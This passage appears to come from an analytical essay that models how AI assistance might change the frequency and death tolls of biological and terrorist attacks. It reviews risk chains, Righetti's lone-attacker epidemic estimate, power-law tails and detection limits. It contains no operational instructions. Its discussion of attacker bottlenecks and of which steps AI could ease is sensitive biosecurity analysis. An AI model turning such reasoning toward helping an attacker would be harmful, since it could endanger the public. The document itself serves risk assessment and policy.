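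The correlation also changes how much AI could increase the number of successful attacks. If AI made unskilled attackers 1.5 times as likely to pass each step, they would complete all five 7.6 times as often. Yet the total number of successful attacks in the example would rise by only 7%, because skilled attackers already carry out nearly all of them. A trial on novices alone could therefore find a large improvement that has little effect on the overall risk.

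### Alternative routes

A risk chain assumes that an attacker must pass step one and step two and so on. Often, though, there is more than one way to complete a step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives the example of a hacker who can enter a network either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If the two routes work with chances a and b, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is

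1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Two routes through a step, each with a 30% chance of success, give a combined chance of 51%. If all five steps had two such routes, the chance of completing the chain would rise from 0.24% to 3.5%, or about 14 times. Two separate five-step plans would only double the chance, to 0.49%. Alternative routes within a plan help much more than a second plan because an attacker who fails on one route can try the other without starting again.

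These figures are upper estimates for most attackers. Someone who fails at one route because they lack skill will probably struggle with the other too, and trying both takes time and money. If the same people always fail at both routes, the second route doesn't raise the chance of success.

Alternative routes also make it harder to identify the step that limits attackers. A very difficult step prevents an attack only if every route goes through it.

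### One very hard step

Sandberg and Nelson found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on attackers, because they can't complete the chain more often than they pass that step. If an attacker has a 90% chance of passing each of four steps and a 1% chance of passing a fifth, their chance of completing all five is 0.66%. Making the four easier steps certain would raise this only to 1%, while raising the chance of passing the hard step to 10% would raise it to 6.6%.

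Montague argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that engineered diseases involve such a step. To cause a global catastrophe, a new disease would have to spread widely. How it spreads depends mostly on the people and surroundings it encounters, so its designers could not calculate its spread in advance and would need repeated, expensive tests. Montague considers this step tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. If so, only a well-resourced group that set out to cause harm could succeed.

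Montague presents this as a challenge to Sandberg and Nelson, wrongly describing them as concluding that weak attackers make up most of the danger. They expected the culprit to be a strong attacker unless there were few steps. Montague does acknowledge that they foresaw how one exceptionally hard step could change the result.

But a single hard step is not enough to rule out weak attackers. Suppose an attack in the invented population takes only one step, which an attacker needs a power of 10,000 to pass half the time. The result depends on how quickly the odds of passing rise with power.

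| Power | Successes if odds rise 9-fold per tenfold power | Successes if odds rise 81-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 5 |

With the gentler curve, the hard step makes attacks much rarer at every level except the top, but the weakest attackers still produce the most successes because there are so many of them. With the steeper curve, the two strongest groups account for 97% of successes. Montague's conclusion therefore requires a step that weak attackers have almost no chance of passing by luck. The need for repeated testing supports this, because each round works like another step in the chain.

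The argument's main weakness is that nobody has measured how hard the step is. Montague offers the model as a substitute for the missing data, and its conclusion follows largely from the assumed difficulty.

The argument also applies only to the very worst outcomes. Montague accepts that an attacker could avoid the hard step by using a known disease, but expects this to do less harm because defenders would already understand the disease. An attack could fall far short of a global catastrophe and still kill thousands of people. Strong attackers might therefore be the most likely to carry out the largest attacks, even if weak ones are the most likely to carry out smaller ones.

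Montague considers small ideological organisations that can pool many members' resources, such as Aum Shinrikyo, a more relevant threat than states, the strongest attackers. States broadly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to wage war.

### How AI help changes the ranking

AI that removes a step, or makes it easy for everyone, mostly helps the attackers who would have failed at it. An attack is then more likely to have come from a weak attacker, as long as the remaining steps are not much harder.

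A general improvement in ability has a similar effect. Suppose an attack takes five steps and AI multiplies the power of everyone in the invented population by ten. The number of successful attacks would rise from about 1,000 to about 10,000. The share carried out by people who started with a power of 1 would grow from 0.1% to 31%, and the largest share would come from those who started with a power of 10, rather than 100. If using AI well took skill, the shift would be smaller.

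In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh (2024) applied the arithmetic of risk chains to data from an OpenAI trial. In the trial, 50 people had a chatbot and the internet, and another 50 had only the internet. Experts scored their written answers to five tasks on a scale from 0 to 10. The tasks roughly matched the five steps in Walsh's chain: planning, acquisition, production, weapon preparation and delivery.

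Walsh treated the scores as probabilities, drew one at random for each step, multiplied the five together, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average chance of completing the chain was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. For an imaginary attack that would kill 100,000 people, the expected death toll rises from 500 to 1,700.

That is a 3.4-fold increase, but it corresponds to raising each step's chance from about 0.35 to 0.44. OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups, and multiplying five small differences can produce a large one even if they are all due to chance. The scores also measure how accurate a written plan is, and writing an accurate plan is easier than carrying it out. Drawing each step separately ignores that someone who answers one task well will probably answer the others well too.

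Walsh kept the death toll the same in both cases for simplicity. In practice, the chance of success and the toll are connected. For example, a more dangerous weapon may be harder to acquire, and a more severe or unusual illness may provoke a stronger public health response.

In June 2024, Walsh thought AI tools could not reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. The model implies that the ranking of attackers could change substantially if AI tools became able to do either reliably.

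Montague argues that AI cannot ease the hardest step because the obstacle is a lack of real-world data, which more computing power would not supply. If Montague is right, AI help with the other steps would matter much less. Specialists with decades of laboratory experience also gave Olvera fairly reassuring answers in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. Olvera concluded that biological weapons are hard to make and that near-term AI may change this less than people expect. Neither source measures how much AI helps with the hardest step.

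The ranking affects which precautions seem worthwhile. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits. It predicts that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available, so it favours safeguards on AI and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. Montague thinks such controls would do little against an organisation rich enough to complete the hardest step, and would rather have intelligence agencies look for the large research programme that such an organisation would need.

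Cassidy Nelson, one of the model's creators, has since written an article with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They argue that AI companies' focus on individuals who might release a virus leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined" (quoted in Mauroni, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*). The model supports that concern when an attack takes many steps, but less so if AI greatly reduces the number of steps.

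## An estimate of AI's effect on lone attackers who seek an epidemic

Unlike the model of strong and weak attackers, Righetti's model predicts how often attacks would succeed. It covers only attacks in which a lone attacker makes and releases a virus that causes an epidemic. An epidemic here is an outbreak that spreads from person to person and kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

The prediction multiplies six numbers:

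deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × escalation × deaths per epidemic

Righetti calculated the result twice, first assuming no further progress in AI and then assuming AI that passes two thresholds of helpfulness. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| | Baseline | AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
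| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

By coincidence, extending the power law for terrorist attacks worldwide to 10,000 deaths also gives a chance of about 0.2% a year. The two calculations use different data, and both extrapolate far beyond any attack on record.

The next table gives the baseline inputs. Where the published values conflict, it shows the ones that best fit the results.

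| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

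### People and laboratory skill

Righetti estimates the number of people by scaling American degree statistics up to the world. American universities award about 2,600 relevant laboratory doctorates a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 year groups rather than all 45 of working age, because fewer people used to study biology and old skills fade. Multiplying by the 60% who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to include other countries, gives about 87,000 people. Righetti raises this to 150,000 after checking it against private estimates. The same method gives about 23 million science graduates and 190 million others, close to the rounded figures in the table.

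Laboratory success is the chance that someone produces a working copy of a known virus in good conditions, with no police to worry about. Three kinds of evidence give very different answers:

- Twelve experts in an earlier study put the chance at 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices.
- Answers to a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies expert prediction, imply 11% for biology PhDs and 1% for science graduates.
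- Error rates in other technical work imply about 13% and 0.02%.

The last pair of estimates assumes a procedure of 100 actions, with an error rate per action of 2% for experts and 8% for novices. It probably underestimates the chance of success, because it assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the attempt fail. Righetti settled on 20% for experts and 1% for novices, which are close to the survey's answers.

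### How long attackers persist

People who keep trying are more likely to succeed, so Righetti also estimated how long attackers would keep trying. The evidence includes the survey, data on how lone terrorists prepared, and case studies of 13 plots with chemical, biological or similar weapons and 14 other lone-attacker plots. As a rough check, Righetti compared this evidence with how quickly people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses.

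In most of these sources, about half the people drop out each time the required effort doubles. Among attackers who have put in one month of serious work, the share who last at least t months is therefore about 1/t, or t^−1. Righetti's 90% interval for the exponent runs from −1.55 to −0.5. In the simulations, 32% last at least three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years.

The share who last a year could plausibly be from 2% to 30%. Many of the plots in the case studies ended in arrest, which makes attackers look less persistent than they were. But people who gave up after a few weeks rarely appear in such records.

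The median survey estimates of a science graduate's chance of laboratory success were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. The following results combine these estimates with the persistence curve, on the assumption that almost nobody succeeds in under three months.

| Time spent | Share of attackers | Chance of success | Successes per 10,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | about 0 | about 0 |
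| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 13 |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 28 |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 56 |

The total is 97 successes, or about 1%, which matches the baseline figure for science graduates. The 8% who work for at least a year produce 58% of the successes, or 63% in Righetti's own calculation.

AI could therefore have a large effect by speeding up the work. Righetti gives an example with ten attackers, of whom eight quit after a month and two continue for three months. If one month of work succeeds 10% of the time and three months' work succeeds 50% of the time, the group averages 1.8 successes. If AI lets everyone do three months' work in one, the average rises to five. But because most novices quit early, AI that helped only after many months of practice would do little for them.

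### From the laboratory to an epidemic

Operational success covers everything outside the laboratory, including acquiring materials, avoiding detection and delivering the virus. Righetti treats this as four hard tasks, each with a 70% chance of success, which gives about 24% overall. Past terrorist plots suggest similar rates, but the median survey answers were lower, at 1–10%. Righetti then adjusts the figure upwards, because people who have succeeded in the laboratory are probably more capable than average.

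The attempt rates rely most on judgement. Righetti gives biology PhDs a rate ten times that of science graduates because they know more about the option and are more likely to succeed. No separate calculation supports the exact figure of 0.3 per million, although biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of baseline attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a reason for doubt: the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

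Righetti estimates the chance of escalation by multiplying a 40% chance that some known virus could start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%. Much of the evidence comes from private conversations that Righetti considers too sensitive to publish, so readers cannot check it.

The estimate bases its death toll on natural epidemics, whose severity is heavy-tailed. In most of the estimates Righetti compares, the average is between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million, so more than half of the average comes from those rare epidemics. The people surveyed thought human-caused epidemics of that size were much less likely than the historical record of natural ones implies.

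### What AI changes

Righetti defines two main thresholds by the results of possible experiments:

- **Laboratory help.** In a randomised trial with 100 science graduates, AI raises the share who produce a known virus within three months by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. The comparison group has the internet and AI of roughly 2023 quality.
- **Operational help.** Science graduates with AI spend two weeks writing an attack plan, and expert judges give the plans an average score of at least 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

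A trial of that size could barely detect an effect at the first threshold. With 50 people in each group, such an effect would mean about five or six successes with AI and one or none without, a difference near the usual limit of statistical significance.

Passing the thresholds changes several inputs at once. The next table adds the changes one at a time, using the central values.

| Change, added to those above it | Chance of an epidemic per year |
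|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Attempt rates double for graduates and others | 1.13% |

The trial would measure only the first of these changes, which accounts for about a third of the increase. The rest are assumptions about how other people would respond to the same AI. Righetti gives reasons for the changes for PhDs and the change in graduates' attempt rate, but not for the large rise in laboratory success among people without science degrees.

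The table omits operational success because Righetti leaves it unchanged. Righetti reasons that AI would help with planning, but the people who got past the laboratory stage would be less capable on average, and the two effects would roughly cancel. The second threshold therefore adds nothing directly to the estimated risk.

The trial measures people who work for three months, but Righetti applies its 11% success rate to everyone who puts in at least one month, and on the persistence curve only a third of them would last three. If AI added 10 percentage points to the success rate only for people who lasted three months or more, the overall rate for graduates would be about 4%, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The higher figure could still be right if AI made the work faster or encouraged people to continue.

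A further scenario adds AI that helps find a virus more likely to cause a pandemic. Righetti raises the chance of escalation to 30% and the average toll to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000, mostly because each epidemic is deadlier.

### Checking the arithmetic

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The summary and results tables describe the operational figure as the share of people who would be caught or stopped. If that were right, biology PhDs would fail more often than novices, and the chance of an epidemic with AI would exceed 2%. The chapter that derives the figure treats it as a success rate, which fits the results much better.

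The value for people without a biology PhD also varies. It is 33% in the summary, 50% in the chapter's text, and 26% in the tables in the chapter and the results. Multiplying the central values shows which one Righetti probably used.

| Operational success without a PhD | People able, baseline | People able, with AI | Chance of an epidemic, baseline | Chance of an epidemic, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
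| 26% | 98,000 | 1.1 million | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| 33% | 119,000 | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 170,000 | 2.1 million | 0.19% | 2.0% |
| Published result | 89,000 | 981,000 | 0.15% | 1.05% |

The closest match is 26%. However, the chapter also counts 22,000 PhDs, 100,000 graduates and 49,000 others who could complete both stages. These add up to 171,000, which is almost twice the published total and fits 50%. These counts may be left over from an earlier draft. The laboratory success rate for people without science degrees is also inconsistent, at 0.05% in the chapter and 0.1% in the results. The lower value fits better.

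The published death figures are lower than the calculation gives, even with the right inputs. A 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, compared with the published 2,000. With AI, the same calculation gives about 26,000, compared with the published 14,000.

This is because the published figures are medians, whereas 2.5 million is a mean. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their ranges and reported the median result. If the average toll of an epidemic follows a log-normal distribution with Righetti's 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million, its median is 1 million.

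Expected deaths should be a mean, which gives full weight to the worst simulations. If the simulated results are roughly log-normal, the published intervals imply a mean of 8,000–9,000 deaths a year at baseline and 60,000–80,000 with AI. The increase would then be at least 50,000 deaths a year, instead of 12,000. The relative increase changes less, and is roughly seven to ten times on either measure.

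The difference affects how the result compares with OpenAI's safety framework, which defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Righetti values 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, using $8.75 million per life, and concludes that the scenario counts as severe harm. The median increase meets only the casualty criterion, while the mean would meet both.

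### Reviewers and forecasters

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were close to Righetti's, though the effect they attributed to AI was somewhat smaller.

| | Baseline | AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

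This is weak confirmation, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft before answering. They also disagreed strongly, which the medians don't show. For some inputs, one reviewer's whole 90% interval lay above another's. Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely than others to become violent extremists, while two thought the opposite. Several objected to the operational input, and one found it too closely tied to laboratory success to estimate separately.

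The FRI's 2025 survey is a better check, since its specialists and superforecasters had not seen Righetti's estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic was about 0.3% a year, rising to about 2% in the scenario most like the AI thresholds, which is again about a sevenfold increase. But these figures include laboratory accidents. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because Righetti used some of the survey's other answers to set the model's inputs.

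A later FRI survey found a weaker link between laboratory skill and risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters how likely humans were to cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or costs $1 trillion. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%. After the forecasters learned that AI had not significantly helped novices in a 2025 trial, the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters who had best predicted the trial's results lowered their estimate from 0.18% to 0.10%.

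Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what would happen if a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%, a little over double the original. Righetti's model produces a sevenfold rise from a gain half as large. Part of the difference between the two results comes from accidents, which more skilled novices would hardly affect. The trial's tasks also covered only parts of the process of making a virus. Even so, the forecasters seem to expect obstacles outside the laboratory to hold back more attackers than the model allows for.

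### An event with no precedent

No lone attacker is known to have caused an epidemic, so the record can hardly test the estimate. If the yearly chance were 0.15%, the chance of no such epidemic in 50 years would be 93%. Even at 1.4% a year, the top of the baseline interval, it would be about 49%. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that the small number of past biological attacks makes it hard to know whether lack of knowledge is what prevents more.

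Righetti accepts that much of the uncertainty may never go away, but argues that decisions about AI must be made anyway and that an explicit model shows where people disagree. The model does show how much the attempt rate matters. The appendix's rate of 0.001 per million is 30 times lower than the main figure for science graduates. Using the lower rate for everyone except biology PhDs hardly changes the baseline, which falls from 0.15% to 0.12%. With AI, however, the chance of an epidemic then reaches only about 0.3%, even if AI doubles that attempt rate. Using the lower rate for PhDs as well reduces the baseline to about 1 in 50,000 a year.

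In the model, AI therefore makes an epidemic seven times as likely, or only a little more than twice as likely, depending on how often novices are assumed to try. Laboratory trials cannot determine how often they would try, but Righetti suggests that government agencies with access to secret cases may be able to narrow the range.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can change their plans as new tools appear. Someone unwilling to work for a year for a 1% chance of success might work for three months for a 20% chance. Righetti doubles the attempt rates of graduates and others to allow for this. Three reviewers considered a similar change, and at least one rejected it as too speculative.

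The size of this response matters because it multiplies the effect of better skills. In Righetti's simulations, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise to those levels, the median exceeds 100,000.

Other influences could push the attempt rate either way. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, which suggests that motives can change quickly without any new technology. Yet the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. Mauroni asks why an angry loner would attempt something so difficult when a rifle is easier to get. The low attempt rates already partly reflect this preference for easier weapons.

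Defenders can adapt too. Righetti's AI estimates describe what could happen if companies and governments added no new safeguards. They are meant to help decide whether safeguards are worth their cost, not to forecast what will happen once an AI system reaches the thresholds.

### Lone attackers, groups and states

In the article that Mauroni quotes, Hersman and Nelson argue that the focus on lone attackers with viruses neglects terrorist groups and states and produces the wrong tests. Making explosives, chemical weapons or biological agents that do not spread between people takes different technical steps from making a virus, so testing whether AI helps someone make a virus reveals little about whether it helps with those weapons. Hersman and Nelson warn that attacks with those weapons could still kill many people.

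Mauroni shares their doubts about the focus on pandemics and is more sceptical about lone attackers. Mauroni thinks an AI without safeguards might help someone handle, grow and store an organism, but that obtaining the right strain and spreading it effectively would remain big obstacles. The attacker would also have to avoid telling anyone. Mauroni would rather have intelligence agencies look for particular groups and states than have governments regulate AI models.

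Righetti gives two reasons for studying lone attackers. The first is the possible death toll. Biological attacks that do not cause epidemics would have to happen more than ten times a year, and kill over 100 people each time, to reach 1,000 deaths a year. The second is that novices can do very little today, so AI could make a bigger difference to them than to skilled individuals and well-funded groups, who may already be able to make a virus without it.

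The second reason is less convincing for groups. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed despite its money and staff. A similar group today could gain as much from AI as a novice, and would have more people to carry out the work.

On the model's central values, biology PhDs account for 76% of baseline attacks and science graduates for 20%, which does not suggest that novices are the main danger at present. With AI past the thresholds, the PhDs' share falls to 21% and the graduates' rises to 61%. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A focus on novices therefore makes sense mainly as preparation for much more helpful AI.

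The model leaves out states and any group of more than five people, so it cannot show whether lone attackers pose a greater risk than those actors. Righetti recommends analyzing those threats separately and regards the estimate as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

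## How AI help could change the distribution of death tolls

Righetti's estimate covers a kind of attack that has never happened. AI could also affect ordinary attacks by changing how many there are, how many people each one kills, or both. These changes can look similar among common attacks but differ greatly among the deadliest.

A single curve is enough to compare them. Clauset and Woodard fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.4 to terrorist attacks that killed at least 10 people. Their data contain 994 such attacks over 40 years, or about 25 a year, so the exceedance rate is

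25 × (x / 10)^−1.4 attacks a year

The table shows how four possible effects of AI would multiply that rate. A fifth, a higher severity cap, needs a separate calculation.

| Deaths, at least | Rate on the original curve | Twice as many attacks | Twice the deaths per attack | Exponent of 2.2 | New attack mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5 a year | × 2 | × 2.6 | × 1.15 | × 1.001 |
| 100 | 1 a year | × 2 | × 2.6 | × 1.6 | × 1.01 |
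| 1,000 | 1 in 25 years | × 2 | × 2.6 | × 2.5 | × 1.2 |
| 2,749 | 1 in 104 years | × 2 | × 2.6 | × 3.1 | × 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 630 years | × 2 | × 2.6 | × 4.0 | × 6.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 400,000 years | × 2 | × 2.6 | × 10 | × 1,800 |

### More attacks

If AI doubles the number of attempts or the share that succeed, attacks of every size become twice as common. This assumes that the additional attacks have the same mix of death tolls as existing ones.

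Something like this has happened without AI. When the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan multiplied the number of deadly attacks, the share that killed at least 10 people stayed at about 8%. Excluding those two countries, the share averaged 7.3%.

### Deadlier attacks

Doubling every death toll increases the number of very deadly attacks more than doubling the number of attacks does. Attacks with at least 500 deaths are 2^1.4, or 2.6, times as common as those with at least 1,000. If every death toll doubled, all of them would kill at least 1,000 people, so attacks that deadly would become 2.6 times as common. Doubling the number of attacks would make them only twice as common. The factor of 2.6 applies at every size from 20 deaths upwards.

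A given proportional increase in death tolls raises the frequency of large attacks more when the tail is lighter. For American mass public shootings, with an exponent of about 3.3, doubling the tolls would make shootings above any given size 4.9 times as common.

Expected deaths do not capture this difference. If the number of attempts, the success rate and deaths per successful attack each rose by 20%, expected deaths would rise by 73%, but attacks above any given size would become 86% more common.

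### A heavier tail

Lowering the exponent from 2.4 to 2.2 leaves the number of severe attacks at 25 a year but makes more of them very deadly. The rate of attacks that kill at least x people grows by a factor of (x / 10)^0.2, which is about 3 for attacks the size of September 11 and 10 for attacks that kill a million people. The average death toll of a severe attack rises from 35 to 60.

In the planning-time model from Clauset, Young and Gleditsch's 2007 paper, an exponent of 2.4 means that a plot's chance of survival shrinks 1.4 times as fast as its potential death toll grows. If AI made potential death tolls grow 17% faster, the ratio would fall to 1.2 and the exponent to 2.2. More plots would also survive long enough to kill 10 people, so severe attacks would become more common.

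Nobody has tested whether plots develop this way, but if they do, a fairly small gain in planning speed could triple the frequency of the worst conventional attacks.

### A higher severity cap

If AI raised the maximum death toll of an attack from 100 to 10,000, the mean death toll of a severe attack would rise from about 22 to 33 with an exponent of 2.4. With an exponent of 1.93, as in Clauset and Woodard's fit to international attacks, it would rise from about 26 to 83.

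The difference arises because each tenfold band of death tolls adds 40% as many deaths as the band below it when the exponent is 2.4, but 17% more deaths than the band below it when the exponent is 1.93.

The calculation assumes that attacks follow the power law up to the cap. If attacks that would have killed more than 100 people instead killed exactly 100, the original mean would be 25 rather than 22.

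Different AI tools might change the distribution in different ways. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research organisation, distinguishes "risk from diffusion" from "risk from amplification". Diffusion occurs when general-purpose chatbots make biological knowledge usable by more people, which would mainly add attempts. Amplification occurs when specialised biological design tools extend what experts can do, which is closer to raising the cap on death tolls. A system with both abilities could have both effects.

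### A new attack mode

The changes so far alter an existing distribution. AI could also make possible a kind of attack that has never succeeded, which would add a distribution of its own:

new exceedance rate = old rate + yearly rate of the new mode × its chance of killing at least x people

In Righetti's model, AI past both thresholds adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Extending the power law for past attacks to 10,000 deaths gives a yearly chance of about 0.16% for an attack that deadly. Adding the increase raises this to 1.06%, which is 6.7 times as high.

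The number of severe attacks, meanwhile, rises from 25 a year to 25.009.

The effect is larger for deadlier attacks. If the death tolls of these epidemics follow a log-normal distribution with Righetti's range of 100,000 to 10 million, half of the epidemics would kill at least a million people. The chance of an attack that deadly would then be about 0.45% a year, compared with 0.00025% on the original curve.

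On the original curve, severe attacks kill an average of about 875 people a year. Righetti's published estimate is that AI help would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, about 14 times that number, and this estimate is a median that is probably too low. Almost all of the added deaths would occur in a few disastrous years.

### How fragile the sixfold figure is

Clauset and Woodard left out September 11 when they fit the power law, so the largest attack they used killed about 500 people. Extending the curve to 10,000 deaths means assuming that it keeps its shape up to 20 times that size. Other reasonable assumptions give very different baseline estimates for attacks that large.

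| Assumption about existing attacks | Chance of 10,000 deaths, per year | With 0.9 points added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | under 0.05% | under 0.95% | over 19 times |
| Power law, exponent 2.5 | 0.08% | 0.98% | 12 times |
| Power law, exponent 2.4 | 0.16% | 1.06% | 6.7 times |
| Power law, exponent 2.3 | 0.31% | 1.21% | 3.9 times |
| International attacks only, exponent 1.93 | about 0.5% | about 1.4% | 2.9 times |
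| No existing mode can kill 10,000 | 0 | 0.9% | no ratio |

The last row may be the most realistic for guns and vehicles, which probably cannot kill 10,000 people in one attack. If so, the new mode would account for the entire far tail.

The choice of database also affects the estimated exponent. When Clauset and Woodard resampled the Global Terrorism Database, the exponents formed two clusters, a larger one around 2.4 and another around 2.93. At 2.4, a tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack 25 times rarer, and at 2.93, 85 times rarer.

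The starting point of this comparison also arguably leaves out Righetti's baseline risk, because the power law comes from a record that contains no epidemics. Adding that baseline gives a rise from 0.31% to 1.21%, or about fourfold.

The added 0.9 points depend on Righetti's inputs, though not on the curve. Median estimates from the model's reviewers imply an increase of only 0.5 points, which would make the far tail about four times as heavy. With the lowest attempt rate in Righetti's appendix for everyone except biology PhDs, the tail would be about twice as heavy. The "more than sixfold" increase is therefore one estimate in a wide range. The more robust result is that a new mode can greatly increase the risk of the worst attacks while barely changing the number of ordinary ones.

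### Why decades of incident data would not reveal it

Some of these changes would show up quickly. With 25 severe attacks a year, chance alone typically moves the count up or down by about five, so a doubling to 50 would be obvious within a year or two. Proving that AI had caused it would be difficult, since wars have changed the count much more.

A fall in the exponent would take longer to detect. The standard error of an estimated exponent is about (alpha − 1) / √n, where n is the number of attacks. Ten years of data, with 250 attacks, would give a standard error of about 0.09, so a fall from 2.4 to 2.2 would be just over two standard errors. But a change in record-keeping, like the one that probably raised the exponent after 1998, could hide the effect of AI or be mistaken for it.

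The new mode would be much harder to detect. At 1.06% a year, there is a 73% chance that 30 years pass without an attack that kills 10,000 people. At the original 0.16%, the chance is 95%. Thirty years without such an attack would therefore favour the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. At the higher rate, it would take about 280 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

New modes are easier to spot when their attacks are common. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. That increase came from human skill in using drones, not from AI, and was noticeable without a statistical model.

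Failed attempts could give an earlier warning of epidemic attacks than deaths would. On Righetti's central inputs, AI past both thresholds doubles the number of serious attempts from about 2.6 to 5.2 a year and raises the chance that someone releases a virus from about 0.75% to 5.25% a year. Only a fifth of releases cause an epidemic. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one release would rise from 14% to 65%. Failed attempts give warning only if investigators detect them and share what they find.

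*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging future risks only from past experience. It starts from the compound Poisson process, a standard insurance model that separates how often losses occur from how large each one is. The model needs a distribution of losses, and nobody can estimate one from past data for an event that has never occurred.

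Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. They recommend keeping the two teams independent and repeating the exercise. The US government already does part of this by asking insurers what they would lose in a hypothetical radioactive bombing in Atlanta. The method could bring overlooked attack modes into a risk estimate, but the probabilities would still be judgements that no incident record could check.

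### Models that separate attempts, success and severity

Several recent models of AI risk use the same three factors: the number of attempts, the chance of success, and the harm per success. They differ in which of these factors AI can change.

Kempkey and colleagues study how smaller wars, such as civil wars and proxy wars, could make catastrophic terrorism more likely as AI improves. They state their judgements using a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "likely" means roughly 55–75% and "a realistic possibility" roughly 40–50%.

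| Source of the change | More attempts | More success | More severe attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters bring skills from conflict zones | Unlikely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI helps plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI helps groups coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |

They are less confident about severity because AI can improve a plan without removing the physical obstacles to carrying it out. Documented plots provide some evidence for AI-assisted planning, but they have very little evidence for AI-enabled coordination. All their judgements assume that the groups get access to sufficiently capable AI.

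The ratings concern only whether a factor would rise, and Kempkey and colleagues warn readers not to infer that the effects are large. This limitation matters most for severity, because a 50% increase in death tolls would make attacks above any given size 1.8 times as common, compared with 1.5 times for a 50% increase in attempts. A rise in severity could therefore matter as much for the deadliest attacks as a rise in attempts, even if it is less likely.

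*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the three factors to compare AI companies' safety rules. For biological attacks, it finds too little evidence to assign numbers to attempts or deaths, or to propose a threshold. Researchers studying cyberattacks can check their estimates against breach reports and tests on real networks, but there are no comparable data for checking expert estimates of each stage of a sophisticated biological attack.

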